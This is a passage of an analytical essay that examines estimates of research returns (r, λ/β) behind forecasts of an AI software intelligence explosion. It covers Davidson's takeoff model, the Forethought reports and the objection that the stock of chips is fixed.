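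For the US economy, by contrast, dividing the growth rates gives 0.27, close to the fitted estimate of 0.25, but the data cannot show that research effort mattered at all. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is 0 and got a p-value of 0.13, which means that if effort had no effect, chance alone would produce an apparent effect at least this strong about 13% of the time. The same test gives 0.004 for Stockfish. The US estimate of 0.25 is therefore informative only if we already believe that research drives productivity.

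For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single measure of progress, which was that efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Because one growth rate cannot determine two exponents, they began with a very broad range of plausible values and used the data to narrow it. The 90% range for r shrank from 0.03–37.5 to 0.82–2.42.

The median λ for vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress about 2.7-fold. The thesis found the opposite, a strong stepping-on-toes effect. But the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, and the starting assumptions already had a median of 1. The data constrain the ratio of λ to β fairly well but barely constrain either one alone, so I wouldn't count this as evidence against the thesis.

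Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and it is based on a crude measure of progress. Erdil and colleagues measured progress by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a study's finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

In the theory, the threshold of 1 applies to the compute needed to run AI systems, because reducing it allows more AI researchers to run at once. But the vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure the number of examples a system needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges this mismatch and gives the most weight to chess. It finds an r above 1 very plausible for software, but does not treat the results as strong evidence that software alone could drive accelerating growth.

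### The takeoff model of 2023

Before these estimates existed, Tom Davidson used the thesis itself in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which forecasts the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. He needed a value for r to predict how research would improve software during that time.

Davidson took the growth of research effort from Besiroglu's counts of authors, weighted by scientists' salaries in each country. After an adjustment for inflation, effort grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (data in the form of networks). For progress, he used OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, which is a continuous growth rate of 52% a year. Dividing this by the 20% for computer vision gave him an r of about 2.5.

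He then halved it to 1.25, because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and he expected them to be slower at cutting the cost of something nobody had built before. His simulations used values from 0.8 to 5.

The result depends heavily on the choice of computer vision. If Davidson had divided the same 52% by the growth of effort in language processing and halved the result, he would have got 0.72, and with graphs he would have got 0.62. He thought all three growth rates were probably too high, and lower rates would raise r, but he also called the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

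Even for computer vision, the two sets of data differ widely. The figures in Erdil and colleagues imply that the number of authors grew about 64% a year, three times as fast as in Davidson's calculation. They counted people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, a group that was tiny in 2012. Their efficiency measure also grew faster, at 92% a year, so the two differences partly cancel. Combining Davidson's efficiency growth with Erdil and colleagues' effort growth gives an r of 0.8, and the reverse combination gives 4.6.

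Davidson's model uses Besiroglu's data on effort but does not depend on Besiroglu's estimate of λ, so the thesis's main finding, that crowding causes most of the fall in productivity, does not affect this calculation. Davidson explains in a footnote that allowing for crowding, or the "stepping-on-toes" effect, leaves the condition for acceleration unchanged because the historical growth rates already reflect it.

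In the model, people do most of the research at first. Davidson expected spending on software research to grow about 25% a year once governments and companies recognised AI's potential, so an r of 1.25 gives software growth of 31% a year. AI systems then take over more of the tasks, which adds to research effort. Better chips and larger budgets also speed up progress, so AI can advance quickly in this model even if r is below 1.

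The summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a median time of about three years from 20% to full automation. The middle 80% of simulations range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A simpler calculation that leaves out any help from AI systems gives eight years. These forecasts were made when AI did very little research, and their median date for full automation was 2043.

### The Forethought reports

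Two reports from the research organisation Forethought rely on Epoch AI's later estimates instead of the thesis. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites Erdil and colleagues' paper and Davidson's earlier report, but does not list the thesis in its references. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) begins with the same Epoch AI estimate and states that both reports draw heavily on that work.

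Eth and Davidson start from the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision and note that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found a value at least as high for language models. They raise this estimate because training efficiency leaves out two kinds of progress. Developers can improve a model after its initial training, for instance by giving it tools, and new methods can make models more capable as well as more efficient to train. Including either kind might double r. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%.

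Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

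The two upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9. The larger one, a doubling, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5, while the smaller one is a judgement. Adjusting upward makes sense, since AI software has improved in ways that training efficiency doesn't measure. But without these adjustments, the two hardware discounts would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.6, so the conclusion that r is probably above 1 depends on the two least certain steps in the estimate.

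Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of their median of 1.2 to three times it. Their probability that progress would accelerate, about 60%, follows almost entirely from that choice. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1. If the median were 0.8 and the range equally wide on that scale, the probability would be 40%.

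They then simulate what happens after AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their central case, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The initial speed-up makes progress fast even if the loop later fades. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. If r stays at 0.8 and the other parameters have their central values, falling research productivity makes each doubling take about 5% longer than the last. Software still doubles 19 times in the first year, which would take almost five years at the recent pace.

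That result depends on the size of the jump, which is as uncertain as r. In interviews, five AI researchers gave estimates ranging from 2-fold to 20-fold for how much this kind of automation would speed up overall AI progress.

### What if the stock of chips is fixed?

The main objection to these models is that estimates of r that count only researchers as an input also include the effect of growing computing power for experiments. That growth would be absent if AI systems did the research on a fixed stock of chips.

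Adding computing power to the idea production function shows how much this could matter. Let L be the number of researchers, K the computing power for research, and s computing's share of the combined research input:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · (L^(1−s) · K^s)^λ

In steady growth, the ratio of the exponents is now:

λ/β = g_A / ((1 − s) · g_L + s · g_K)

If chips are fixed and AI systems do all the research, L grows with A but K does not. The growth rate is then proportional to A^((1−s)λ − β), so progress accelerates only if (1 − s) · λ/β is above 1.

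Rough figures for OpenAI between late 2022 and 2025 illustrate the size of the correction. Its staff grew about 85% a year and its computing power 130%, both as continuous rates, while the training efficiency of language models grew about 110%. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives a λ/β of 1.3, which looks like enough for an explosion. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, roughly its share of research spending, including it lowers λ/β to 0.96. If the chips are held fixed, only the other third of the input can grow, which reduces the figure to 0.32.

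The estimated returns depend on computing's share. They are 0.51 if the share is a half and 0.71 if it is the 35% that Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson found in computer vision, both below 1. These figures are calculated as if OpenAI's software progress came only from its own staff and computers. OpenAI has also benefited from academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true returns may be higher.

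Davidson and Houlden account for this problem. Their two hardware discounts together cut r by 58%, close to the 60% cut from the equation above with a computing share of a half. The remaining disagreement comes mostly from their upward adjustments. Multiplying by 2.9 raises 0.51 to 1.5 and 0.32 to 0.93. To tell which side of the threshold we are on, we would need to know both how heavily research depends on computing power and how much progress the efficiency data leave out.

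Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new algorithm lets researchers train the same model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. In the equation, K would then grow with A even without new chips, and the threshold would apply to the full λ/β, which is 0.96 in the OpenAI example, instead of to 0.32.

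Eth and Davidson concede that this works only if the experiments researchers need stay the same size. As AI systems improve, tests on small models may stop being informative. But researchers can sometimes extrapolate a long way from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to catch bugs before running an experiment, stop unpromising experiments early and shift towards methods that need little computation. These are plausible ways to save computing power, but each has a limit. Once researchers have eliminated wasted experiments, for example, they can save no more that way.

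The equation also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is 1. If σ were 0.7, as in US manufacturing, and computing's share were half, even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research input only about fivefold. The loop would then eventually die out, however high λ/β was, unless experiments became cheaper.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured computing power directly, σ was well above 1, so researchers could easily replace computing power. When they measured computing power by the number of leading-edge experiments it could support, σ was close to 0, so extra researchers would be almost useless without more chips. Four companies provide too little data to choose between these results.

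The choice of measure is also a problem for Forethought's argument. Davidson and Houlden keep their first hardware discount small partly because the number of experiments at the largest scale has not grown. Companies have more computing power, but each of these experiments needs more too. If progress depends on these experiments, growing computing power contributed less to past progress than the objection supposes. But Whitfill and Wu found that researchers and computing power are hardest to substitute for each other when computing power is measured by the number of such experiments.

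Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would finish within 20 months, or within eight months if each took 75% as long. Progress would accelerate less sharply, because less of each gain would go toward building more capable systems.
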